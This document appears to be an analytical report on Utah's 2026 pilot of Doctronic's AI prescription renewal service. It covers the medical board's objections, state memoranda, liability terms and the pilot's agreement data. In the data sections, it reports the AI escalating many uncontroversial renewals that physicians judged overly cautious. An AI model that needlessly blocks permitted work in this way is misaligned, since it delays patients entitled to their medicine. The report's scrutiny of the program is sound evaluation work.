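Board members had already complained to Zach Boyd, who directs the Office of AI Policy, when he came to their March 19 meeting. Several told him that renewing drugs without seeing the patient was essentially practicing medicine without a license, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. Some objected to particular drugs on the list, and the board worried about who would be liable for a mistake. Boyd said individual physicians could not opt out because Doctronic dealt directly with consumers and the choice belonged to the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician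 who chairs the board, was afraid "that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths."

### The board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dated its letter April 20, although the Associated Press later placed it in March. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, eight of them physicians and three of them physician assistants. One physician and the two public members did not sign.

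The board argued that no renewal is merely administrative, because each one "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making." This describes careful practice well, but it does not settle whether software can do the reassessing. Doctronic's AI asks patients about side effects, interactions and effectiveness. The board did not discuss those questions or give an example of a bad renewal. Smith was more specific in July, telling Perrone that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' medical histories have often changed when they return after six months.

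The other complaint was that nobody had consulted the board. Its members learned of the agreement only after patients could use the service, and Smith said they heard about it from the news. The letter dates the agreement to January 6, but that was the day it was announced. The parties had signed it more than two months earlier, so the state had more time to consult the board than that date suggests.

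The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal in advance. It warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety and strongly recommended suspending the program immediately, pending further discussion.

### The state's refusal

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, refused the next day. Their letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), relied mainly on the pilot's first phase, in which a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They argued that this meant the program was already operating safely and at the standard of care.

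That was a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but a poor answer to the board's larger objection to renewals without a clinician's judgment, because the pilot is designed to remove advance approval. Physician review also protects patients only to the extent that the physician has the relevant facts. Doctronic's reviewers do not have to obtain a patient's full medical record, a gap that Boyd's own office examined two weeks later.

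Boyd and Steinagel also pointed to the outside clinicians who had vetted the plan before launch. KUER asked the Department of Commerce what those clinicians had concluded overall and got no immediate response. The department told KUER that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions" about how the pilot worked. That may be partly right, because the board's letter did not mention that physicians were approving every renewal in the first phase, although Boyd and Steinagel wrote that Boyd had explained this at the March meeting.

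The remaining argument was about authority. The board advises the licensing division and the department on the practice of medicine, but state law did not require either to consult it. This explains why the state could go ahead without the board, but not why it chose to. Doctronic had expected the board to have some part. In its proposal, which became part of the contract, the company wrote that the pilot would let the board learn from the experience, and promised that the board would receive the results of its performance tests.

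In a footnote, Boyd and Steinagel objected to how the board had produced its letter, telling members that such recommendations may come only from public meetings. On May 21, after a briefing on the open meetings law, the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both public members, who had not signed the letter, were present and explained why, but the minutes omit their reasons. The state still did not suspend the pilot.

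### What a dispensing record leaves out

Between the two letters and that vote, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered one of the critics' main complaints, that Doctronic renews prescriptions without seeing the patient's electronic health record. In a May 6 memorandum, the office examined whether the state should make access to the record a condition of the pilot.

The office openly acknowledged that Doctronic lacked patients' health records. It called a health record "a clinical narrative" and a dispensing record "a fill record." Besides test results, new diagnoses and hospital notes, a health record may show a recent pregnancy, which matters because some common drugs can harm a fetus. It may also include blood pressure readings low enough to suggest that a dose is now too strong, a bad reaction to a single tablet, or a doctor's suspicion that the patient is passing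 the drug on to someone else. A patient might not mention any of this to a chatbot.

The office then compared Doctronic with ordinary care rather than ideal care. It pointed to pharmacists' emergency supplies, telehealth renewals, hurried approvals in doctors' offices, and emergency departments, where doctors often rely on the patient's word or on the same Surescripts data that Doctronic uses. Most American hospitals and doctors' offices keep electronic records, but these often do not reach the next place a patient goes. The office argued that requiring Doctronic to have patients' records would hold it to a standard that several accepted services do not meet.

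The office weakened this argument itself. Emergency doctors usually prescribe short courses and can examine the patient, which partly makes up for a missing history. Doctronic treats long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most because the dose that suited someone last year may not suit them now. The closest comparison is therefore with the patient's regular practice. A clinician there may approve a renewal without checking the last potassium result but can look it up if something seems wrong, while Doctronic's AI and its reviewing physician may have no such record to check.

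### Encouragement instead of a requirement

The office set out three options.

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| **A: Requirement** | Renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record through a health data network, or if the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, after which Doctronic keeps its own record |
| **B: Encouragement** | Recommend record retrieval or the free appointment on the patient's first or second visit to the site; if the patient declines, note the reason and continue |
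| **C: No change** | Carry on under the existing terms |

The office recommended B, mainly because a requirement could exclude the people who need the service most. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and national estimates of about 10% to 25%.

Those figures overstate the problem with option A, because a patient with no doctor and no retrievable record could still have used the service by accepting the free appointment. Option A would have excluded only those who refused the appointment or could not manage one, and the office had no estimate of how many there were. It would also have been less protective than it sounds, because a video call can reveal symptoms and confusion about doses but does not provide past test results, such as those from a kidney test last spring.

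The office gave two other reasons. It judged that patients under option B would be about as well protected as those who use other renewal services with limited records. It also expected the pilot's data, including data on why patients decline to share their records, to be valuable enough to outweigh the remaining risk. Researchers justify clinical trials the same way, and the argument has some force here because nobody yet knows how safe AI renewals are. But people who came to the site for a renewal bear the risk, largely for the benefit of future patients and policymakers.

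The office weighed that risk against an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. If quick renewals keep people on their medicine, a stricter rule could also do harm. This argument depends on Doctronic reaching people who would otherwise have stopped taking their medicine, which the pilot had not yet shown.

### The claim that drugs needing blood tests are excluded

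Much of the case for option B rests on the office's statement that the formulary excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring." The office reasoned that this exclusion had already removed the medicines for which a health record would matter most, so it judged the extra safety from option A to be modest.

The formulary does not support this, because it includes levothyroxine, the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) names both as drugs that need blood tests to be used safely. Someone whose levothyroxine dose is slightly too high may feel well for years while the excess thins their bones and raises their risk of an irregular heartbeat. Doctors usually catch this with a yearly blood test. Sacubitril-valsartan can raise potassium and impair the kidneys, so its US label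 includes instructions to monitor potassium and kidney function.

Other exceptions include metformin, lisinopril, spironolactone and furosemide, which are all on the formulary and for which doctors routinely order blood tests. The office cited the October 2025 agreement as its source for the exclusion, but the agreement contains no such rule. It requires the AI to ask whether patients have completed "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests," a question that would have little purpose if none of the drugs needed them. The memorandum also contradicts itself by giving kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as examples of what a health record can add, and later proposing mandatory blood tests for several drugs on the list.

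The office may have meant only the drugs that need the closest monitoring, such as warfarin, which the list leaves out. If so, the statement is roughly true but supports a much weaker conclusion, because test results still matter for many of the drugs on the list.

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and two colleagues, appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine on August 31. According to Nonalgorithmic, the researchers found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic's system can see patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. In the pilot's later phases, the main safeguard will be the AI's own decision about which cases need a doctor. It can refer a patient who reports a worrying symptom, but high potassium, which a lab test would show, may cause no symptoms.

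Instead of Option A, the state could have filled this gap by requiring a recent test result only for drugs that call for one. Someone taking spironolactone would then have needed a potassium result, while someone renewing an allergy tablet would have shared nothing. The office proposed this kind of rule later in the same memorandum, but only for a few drugs.

### New checks for particular drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office asked Doctronic to document the following safeguards.

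| Drug | Before the AI renews it | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide (irregular heartbeat) | Remove it from the list | None |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (prevent blood clots) | Ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and recent or planned procedures; send any "yes" to a physician; have current laboratory results on file | First supply limited to 30 days; physician visit at about day 90 to check kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug; physician review twice a year |
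| Prednisone and methylprednisolone (steroids) | Never renew a short course with a tapering dose | For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months, covering blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic for high blood pressure) | Have a basic blood test on file "within 30 days of the first refill" | Physician visit at day 90 to recheck blood salts and blood pressure |

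The case against flecainide was strong. In 1989, researchers halted part of CAST, a large trial, because patients who had survived a heart attack were dying more often on flecainide or a related drug than on a placebo. A patient who has had a heart attack since the original prescription should therefore normally stop taking it. The office wrote that outside clinicians had recommended removing several risky drugs before launch and that the state had done so. Whether those clinicians missed flecainide or thought it acceptable, board members noticed a danger that the earlier review had left in place, which supports their complaint about not being consulted.

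For anticoagulants, a test result can matter as much as the interview. The US label for apixaban recommends half the usual dose for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5, which suggests weak kidneys. Suppose a man weighing 75 kilograms has a creatinine level of 1.6. The full dose is right until his 80th birthday, when it becomes twice what the label recommends. Doctronic has his age and can ask his weight, but without the creatinine result it can't determine that the dose should change.

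Under the proposed checks, the AI would need that result before renewing his apixaban. He would also see a physician after three months and have a physician's review twice a year, which is close to ordinary care. The AI would save him little more than a few phone calls, but that may be appropriate for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

The list looks like a response to the complaints rather than a fresh review of the whole formulary. A blood test is mandatory for chlorthalidone but not for the closely related hydrochlorothiazide, which can also lower potassium and sodium. In the Diuretic Comparison Project, a trial in older veterans published in 2022, 6.0% of patients taking chlorthalidone developed low potassium, compared with 4.4% of those taking hydrochlorothiazide. A difference that small hardly justifies requiring the test for only one of the drugs. The chlorthalidone rule is also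 unclear, since "within 30 days of the first refill" could mean before or after it.

The state adopted at least part of this. Boyd's State of Utah slides for the board list one drug removed from the formulary, better requirements for health records and continuity of care, and "clarification of process on certain drugs." Perrone reported in July that the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. The headache medicine containing butalbital is also no longer on the formulary, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

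The slides do not specify the new process for "certain drugs," so it remains unclear whether a patient on apixaban must now have a kidney test on file. The office could have required one, because under the October agreement Doctronic must follow any additional safeguards the office prescribes, and the office's director can approve written changes to the service. A published amendment listing the exact checks would have made clear whether the test is required.

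### Who pays when a renewal goes wrong

In the October agreement, Utah left injured patients' legal rights intact, but Doctronic tried to limit those rights in its terms of service, which patients accept when they use the site.

In the memorandum, the office objected to several of these terms, including one that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The same section disclaimed a doctor–patient relationship, which a patient normally has to establish to win a malpractice case, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renews one drug every 90 days at $4 pays $8 in six months, so the cap would be $200, which would not cover a night in the hospital after a serious bleed.

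The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and exempt renewals from the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic takes part in issuing prescriptions and so exercises the kind of judgment for which doctors can be sued. This was one of the strongest parts of the memorandum, but it came more than four months after patients started using the service. The office has since changed its procedure and now tells applicants, on its Regulatory Relief Process page, to hand over their customer agreements and insurance policy before the state negotiates a deal.

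Boyd's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. But in August, according to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator hears a dispute instead of a court. They may have read an earlier version, or Doctronic may have changed the terms only for renewals. The memorandum had not mentioned arbitration.

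Some of these clauses might fail if a patient challenged them. Courts in many states refuse to enforce a waiver of medical negligence claims that a patient accepted before treatment, though they are much more willing to enforce arbitration clauses. Even an invalid clause can discourage a patient from suing or a lawyer from taking a small case.

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The policy makes it more likely that there will be money to compensate a harmed patient, but liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally responsible. If the terms of service succeeded in excluding that responsibility, the patient could get nothing from the insurer either. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, said in the same article that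 courts have not worked out who is liable for medical AI errors, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared automated renewals with ordinary ones, where a patient can identify a clinician who has a license, answers to a board and carries insurance. With an automated renewal, responsibility could lie with the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state agency, the pharmacy, or the patient who accepted the terms. They also noted that the agreement frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and provide them on request. Without that duty, a patient who needs the transcript to show that the AI never asked about bleeding might have to sue before being able to demand Doctronic's logs.

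### Mello's warning about gradual expansion

Mello published *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) in JAMA Health Forum on March 19, the day Boyd first met the board. She thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand," and she took the reasons for it seriously. Many patients cannot easily get to a doctor or afford a visit, and cuts to Medicaid and insurance subsidies are likely to make this worse. Doctors who answer renewal requests by email do this unpaid, on top of a heavy administrative load.

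She also raised a drawback that neither the board nor the state had discussed in their letters. According to a Stanford summary of the article, doctors use the end of a prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A man who comes in about his cholesterol tablets might leave with an appointment for a colon cancer screening. If an AI renews the tablets correctly every time, he could miss that screening, and measures of the AI's accuracy would not show it. The agreement limits how many times patients can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, which would reduce this problem, but a short telehealth call about one drug would satisfy that rule.

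In March, Mello criticized the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation, and the state later added outside validation of Doctronic's data. She also worried that the pilot would grow. In the Stanford Law School article, she said that most of the roughly 190 drugs are low-risk, but that people approve one AI deployment and soon accept a much larger role for AI than they first had in mind. She wanted someone to be firmly in control when that happens, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

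If renewals prove safe, it would make sense to expand to other uses. The risk is that the state approves each new use because it resembles the last one, before anyone has measured the last one's results. Utah had approved Legion Health's AI for some psychiatric renewals by April, while Doctronic was still in its first phase. There are also few legal obstacles. A company needs the agreement of two state offices for a new use of AI, and neither has to hold a public hearing or get the medical board's consent.

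### The board gets a role in later reviews

The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but other organizations supported its position. Public Citizen (2026) endorsed the call on May 13. On June 25, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It argued that evaluators should check not only whether the AI's decisions match a physician's, but also whether it misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals, or produces worse results for disadvantaged groups. In July, eleven organizations sent a letter, published by Public Citizen, asking the Federation of State Medical Boards to push boards across the country to oppose such systems.

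The federation had already sent two representatives to a special meeting of the Utah Medical Board on June 18. They said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and that it had written none for AI acting alone, according to the board's minutes. Jaiswal and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who co-wrote the JAMA Internal Medicine paper, also spoke. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

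In the slides, Boyd asked the board to help assess the current pilots and evaluate about 40 proposals for new ones. The office's published procedure now includes members of the relevant boards among its outside reviewers. By September, the medical board's agenda, posted by the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026), included an update from an AI working group. The board can now raise a concern like the one about flecainide before patients use a product, although the state can still overrule the board.

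## What the pilot's results show, January to October 2026

When the medical board called for a suspension in April, nobody outside the state government and Doctronic had seen much data. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, according to a status update on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself had rated the cases in which its AI and its physicians disagreed, using a published scale of medical risk, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk." The update did not name the scale or give the number of cases.

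### The first five months in percentages

In May, the state released a data sheet covering the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as a complication or a need for new lab tests.

The sheet gave two agreement rates for the recommended renewals. The first physician to review them agreed with 91%. For the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

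Applied to 100 typical requests, these rates give roughly the following counts.

| What the AI did | What physicians concluded | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 2 |
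| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure excludes escalated cases. With those included, physicians agreed with the AI on about 89% of requests. Most disagreements arose because the AI was too cautious, which is the safer kind of error.

The 97% figure also depends on a generous rule that one physician's approval is enough. A second physician examined the renewals that the first had questioned, but apparently not those the first had accepted. If second physicians would also have questioned 9% of all the recommendations, including the 3% that both questioned, at least one of the two would have questioned 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%. The same system would then score about 85% if both physicians had to approve.

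The second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases that the first had questioned. Doctors evidently differ on how much they need to know before renewing a drug, so agreement with a doctor is a loose standard for judging the AI. If the first physician wanted a potassium result and the second did not, the result could have shown who was right. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare reports whether anyone obtained the missing results.

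All of these judgments relied on the information the AI had gathered, so the agreement rate mostly measures whether the AI draws sensible conclusions from that information. It is much less useful for detecting errors caused by missing information, which were the main worry of the board and the researchers.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Deseret News reported in April that the company had about 20 doctors available to consult, so the second reviewer was probably a colleague of the first.

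Neither outlet's account of the data sheet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. An observed rate of 97% would be compatible with a true rate of about 91% to 99% if physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, or about 96% to 98% if they had reviewed 1,000.

### Tuning the AI to approve more

Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Perrone that Doctronic's system had been overly cautious, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said the state was not rushing to reduce it.

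Doctronic has more reason to hurry, because every escalation takes up a doctor's time. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in light of these results.

Tuning could help the nine patients in every 100 whom the AI escalated needlessly. But a looser threshold would probably also approve some of the 19 who did need a doctor, because if the AI could already tell the two groups apart, it would presumably have approved the nine. The results from the first five months would then describe an earlier version of the product, so the office would need to count agreement separately for each version, or at least restart the count after a large change.

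### The October data: 2,317 requests

Counts of renewal requests became public on October 22, when the radio station KUER published data Doctronic had reported to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the service received 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter.

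That seems inconsistent with the spring figures. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of 2,317 requests, the total would have been nearly 1,700. The most likely explanation is that the 72% applied only to cases that reached a clinical decision, and that most requests never reached one.

Nonalgorithmic does not define "completed," which has at least two plausible meanings. If it means that the AI recommended a renewal, and the 72% rate held through September, then the AI assessed at most about 830 cases and roughly 1,480 requests ended earlier. If it means that the AI decided either for or against renewal, then at the same rate it recommended at most about 430 renewals, and more than 1,700 requests ended earlier. Under either meaning, nearly two-thirds of the requests or more would have ended before the AI decided whether the patient should keep taking the drug.

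The published summary does not account for these requests either. Given how the service works, a patient might have lived outside Utah, failed the identity check, submitted a label that the software could not read, asked for a drug that was not on the list, or given up. Some patients probably still got their medicine through Doctronic, since Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company could offer a free video visit to those whom the AI did not clear. Others would have had to go back to their own doctor or pharmacy.

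The case for the pilot is that patients who struggle to get a renewal can now get one easily. If the AI does not complete three in four requests, many patients still face an obstacle, and those with old labels, unusual drugs or poor phones may face it most often. The incomplete requests are not evidence of danger, since the system should reject a blurry photograph.

### Thirteen flagged renewals

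In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they made up at least slightly over 2% of those requests. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. If the 13 account for the other 3%, physicians had reviewed between about 370 and 520 recommended renewals, allowing for rounding. That range would fit either meaning of "completed."

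The 13 cases are more informative about the AI than the absence of injuries, because they show what it would have done without physician review. Those renewals would not necessarily have caused harm. In the spring data, reviewers who disagreed typically wanted more information, and a patient whose kidney test is overdue often turns out to have healthy kidneys. The summary omits the drugs involved and the seriousness of the concerns, so a missed interaction with a blood thinner would count the same as an overdue thyroid test.

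At the same rate, 20,000 renewals would include more than 430 that two physicians would both have questioned. A physician would catch these before they reached the pharmacy only in phase one.

Until recently, nobody outside Doctronic had checked these judgments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state has now begun its own review, using 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. This is an improvement because the volunteers do not work for Doctronic. The workload is also feasible, since 10 clinicians could cover 600 cases by reading 60 each, or 120 each if two clinicians read each case.

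How much the review can show will depend on its design. Clinicians who see the AI's recommendation first may tend to agree with it, so ideally they should decide each case before seeing its answer. They should also read a sample of the escalated and abandoned requests. They will need patients' health records too, or they will miss the same things the AI does. The state does not appear to have published the volunteers' findings by early December.

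### How far the pilot has advanced

Phase one covers the first 250 patients under the October 2025 contract, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted. By January, Doctronic's founders were telling Nolan that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. With nine classes, that would be at least 2,250 renewals.

By September the service had received 2,317 requests and had probably handled more than 250 patients, even allowing for people who renewed several drugs. Had the contract's wording not changed, physicians might already have stopped approving orders in advance.

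Accounts differ on whether the drug classes advance together. Deseret News reported in late April that Doctronic had to reach 250 prescriptions in all nine classes before leaving phase one, and had not done so. Under that rule, the least-prescribed class would delay the others. The office's FAQ, however, describes each group of drugs as advancing separately.

All nine classes were still in phase one in the summer, when Perrone and Fierce Healthcare described the pilot. Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have published a count for each class or announced since then that any class has moved on. The October total of fewer than 600 completed renewals could bring at most two classes to 250. If every request counted instead, the average would be 257 per class, and all nine could have reached 250 only if the requests were split almost equally among them.

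The drug groups almost certainly did not all reach 250 requests within nine months. The original formulary has 50 drugs for inflammation and pain and 42 for the heart and circulation, but only eight for the eyes, seven for men's health and five that prevent blood clots. If each drug had received the same number of requests, the clot-preventing drugs would have received about 60 in nine months and would need roughly three years to reach 250.

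Even a full count can mislead, because the classes mix drugs with very different risks, and a class could pass because of its lowest-risk drugs. Aspirin is one of the five clot-preventing drugs, so its renewals count toward the same 250 as those for apixaban and rivaroxaban. The heart class includes atorvastatin, which most patients can take for years without trouble, along with furosemide and sacubitril-valsartan.

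Sources also now disagree about how many renewals physicians will review after phase one. The contract requires physicians to review every one of the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the fact, and Nonalgorithmic describes the same arrangement for each group of drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. If two physicians would question 2% to 3% of renewals, as the data so far suggest, 1,000 renewals would contain 20 to 30 such cases. A full review could find nearly all of them, while a 10% sample would find two or three on average. The contract's version should apply unless the office has approved a change in writing.

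The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in November, which suggests the state granted an extension. An extension would delay Doctronic's final report, which must cover any harm to users and any lawsuits.

### What the absence of reported harm can prove

Doctronic's claim of no adverse events is good news, but 600 renewals are too few to establish that serious harm is rare. Suppose each renewal has the same small chance, *p*, of seriously harming the patient. The chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* renewals is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for calling such a result implausible, once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

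For 600 renewals, the limit is 3/600, or 1 in 200. If the AI recommended only 430 renewals, the limit is about 1 in 140. The true rate may be far lower, but the data cannot rule out 100 seriously harmed patients in every 20,000 renewals.

Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 renewals with no harm, which would take nearly four years at the pace of the first nine months.

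The calculation assumes that Doctronic learns of every injury, but the contract requires it to report only those it becomes aware of. The limit would double to 1 in 100 if Doctronic heard about half of the injuries, and rise to 1 in 20 if it heard about one in ten. Some harm, such as bone loss from too much levothyroxine, also takes longer to appear than the pilot has lasted.

A more basic problem with using the clean record to support automation is that, as far as the published accounts show, a physician authorized every renewal before the pharmacy received it. The record therefore reflects the AI and a physician working together. It supports continuing phase one, but provides very little evidence about what would happen if physicians no longer authorized each renewal first.

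The October figures also have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the AI is better or worse than the care these patients would otherwise have had. Ordinary renewals harm some patients too, and nobody in the pilot has measured how many. Two physicians reviewing 600 renewals from a busy clinic might also flag 13, or three, or 30.

The patients also chose to use the service. In its May 6 memorandum, the Utah Department of Commerce conceded that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence," partly because it did not know how users differed from other patients. The AI could look safer than it is if people with complicated illnesses prefer to see a doctor, or less safe if people without a doctor arrive with outdated prescriptions, which are harder to handle. Repeat customers may add to the uncertainty, since 600 renewals provide less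 evidence if they come from 300 people than if they come from 600.

Nearly all the figures come from Doctronic, which has an interest in good results. At $4 each, all 2,317 requests would have brought in less than $10,000, so the company benefits from the pilot mainly by showing other states and customers that its system works. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, and that the state was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith." Doctronic told Perrone it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies by the end of the year. Peer review would help with the methods, but the underlying records would still come from the company.

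An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

### Benefits so far

The state acknowledged in its status update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect the main safety measures first and leave economic and health outcomes for later. That order is sensible for protecting patients, but it means the state may have to decide whether to reduce physician review before it knows what patients gain from the service.

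The office had heard anecdotes from people who said the service works in several languages and at any hour, answers immediately, and sometimes takes a fuller medical history than they were used to. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient's prescription had run out of refills. These accounts are plausible, and a chatbot that asks every question every time could well be more thorough than a hurried clinician. The office did not say how many people reported these benefits or compare the AI's interviews with those of doctors.

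Demand has been modest. Patients made 2,317 requests in nine months, a rate of about 3,100 a year, and some made more than one. The founders had hoped for tens of thousands of users. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts," with many people renewing a second or third drug almost immediately. This suggests that patients who complete the process find it easy, but it does not show whether the service improves their health.

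The pilot cannot have saved physicians much work yet. For every 100 cases in the spring data, physicians reviewed 72 recommendations, gave a second opinion on about six of them, and handled 28 escalations, which makes about 106 tasks in all. Reviewing a case the AI has prepared may be quicker than starting from scratch, but the published results do not include how long physicians took. At the current settings, 28 of every 100 cases would still need a physician even if physicians stopped reviewing the AI's recommendations.

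The largest possible benefit is that more people keep taking their medicine. According to the May memorandum, the pilot was expected to produce evidence on this, waiting times and convenience for rural patients, but Utah has published no results on any of the three. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the national problem of missed medication to friction in getting a prescription. A renewal service could address only part of that 30%, because by his description it includes people who cannot afford the drug.

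To know whether Doctronic helps with the rest, the state would have to find out what its users would have done without it. Each renewal counts as one completed request, however much it helps the patient. A renewal in half an hour greatly helps a woman who has been without her blood pressure tablets for a month and can't get an appointment for another two months. It only saves a phone call for a man who renews two weeks early and whose own doctor would have approved the same order the next morning.

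## Utah's further pilots and other states, spring to December 2026

Doctronic's 12-month agreement reached its scheduled end in late October 2026, when Utah had data on fewer than 600 completed renewals. Neither the state nor the company appears to have announced what happened next. On November 25, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ still called any continuation past October "a decision this office has to make." It also discusses Doctronic in the present tense alongside newer pilots, and Nonalgorithmic found the service still available in November.

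An extension is the most likely explanation, but the office may not have updated its website. If Utah granted both extensions that state law now allows, the pilot could last until October 2028.

The service could also have continued without an extension, at least in its first phase. As far as public accounts show, a physician was still approving every renewal, and physicians need no waiver to prescribe. But Doctronic's doctors would have lost the state's promise not to discipline them for relying on the AI, and the company could not have let the AI send orders directly. The office's annual report to the Legislature, due by November 30, has to cover the agreements in place, so it should show whether Doctronic's was extended.

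The terms of any extension matter more than its date. The office lists only two contract changes in the FAQ: the removal of two drugs and a rule that each drug group advances separately. It does not mention a required agreement rate or mandatory blood tests for a second year.

### Four newer pilots

Utah approved other companies before it had Doctronic's results. It signed an agreement with Legion Health in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic, at about the time the medical board first complained to Zach Boyd. Three more pilots followed in October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these pilots could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

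| Company | Task | Main limits | Human review at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | No antipsychotics or controlled substances; no new drugs or dose changes | A physician approves each of the first 250 requests |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | Only drugs on its own formulary; no controlled substances or dose changes | A physician approves each renewal |
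| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and writes first prescriptions | Adults only; no oral drugs; no severe acne | Two physicians approve each prescription |
| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic floor therapy after childbirth | Assessments, symptom screening and conservative exercises | A licensed clinician reviews the work |

The expansion broadly follows a plan. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* lists diagnostic support, new prescriptions, mental health and specialty care as the areas that interested Utah after renewals. The October pilots cover new prescriptions and specialty care, but no drug group in Doctronic's pilot is known to have left the first phase. Utah therefore approved software to make diagnoses before it had tested whether software could safely renew a prescription without a doctor's prior approval.

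### Psychiatric renewals and a stricter passing score

Legion's AI renews maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, which are commonly used for depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce justified the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers in most counties, which it said leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. Quick renewals could help these patients, because stopping an SSRI suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety, and the depression may return.

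The AI must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. These rules are sensible, but most depend on the patient being honest. A man who has been thinking about suicide may deny it to get his tablets that day, while a psychiatrist who has known him for years might notice that something is wrong.

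Utah set passing scores for Legion that Doctronic's original contract lacked. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They then review the next 1,000 after the fact and must agree on more than 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, they check random samples each month.

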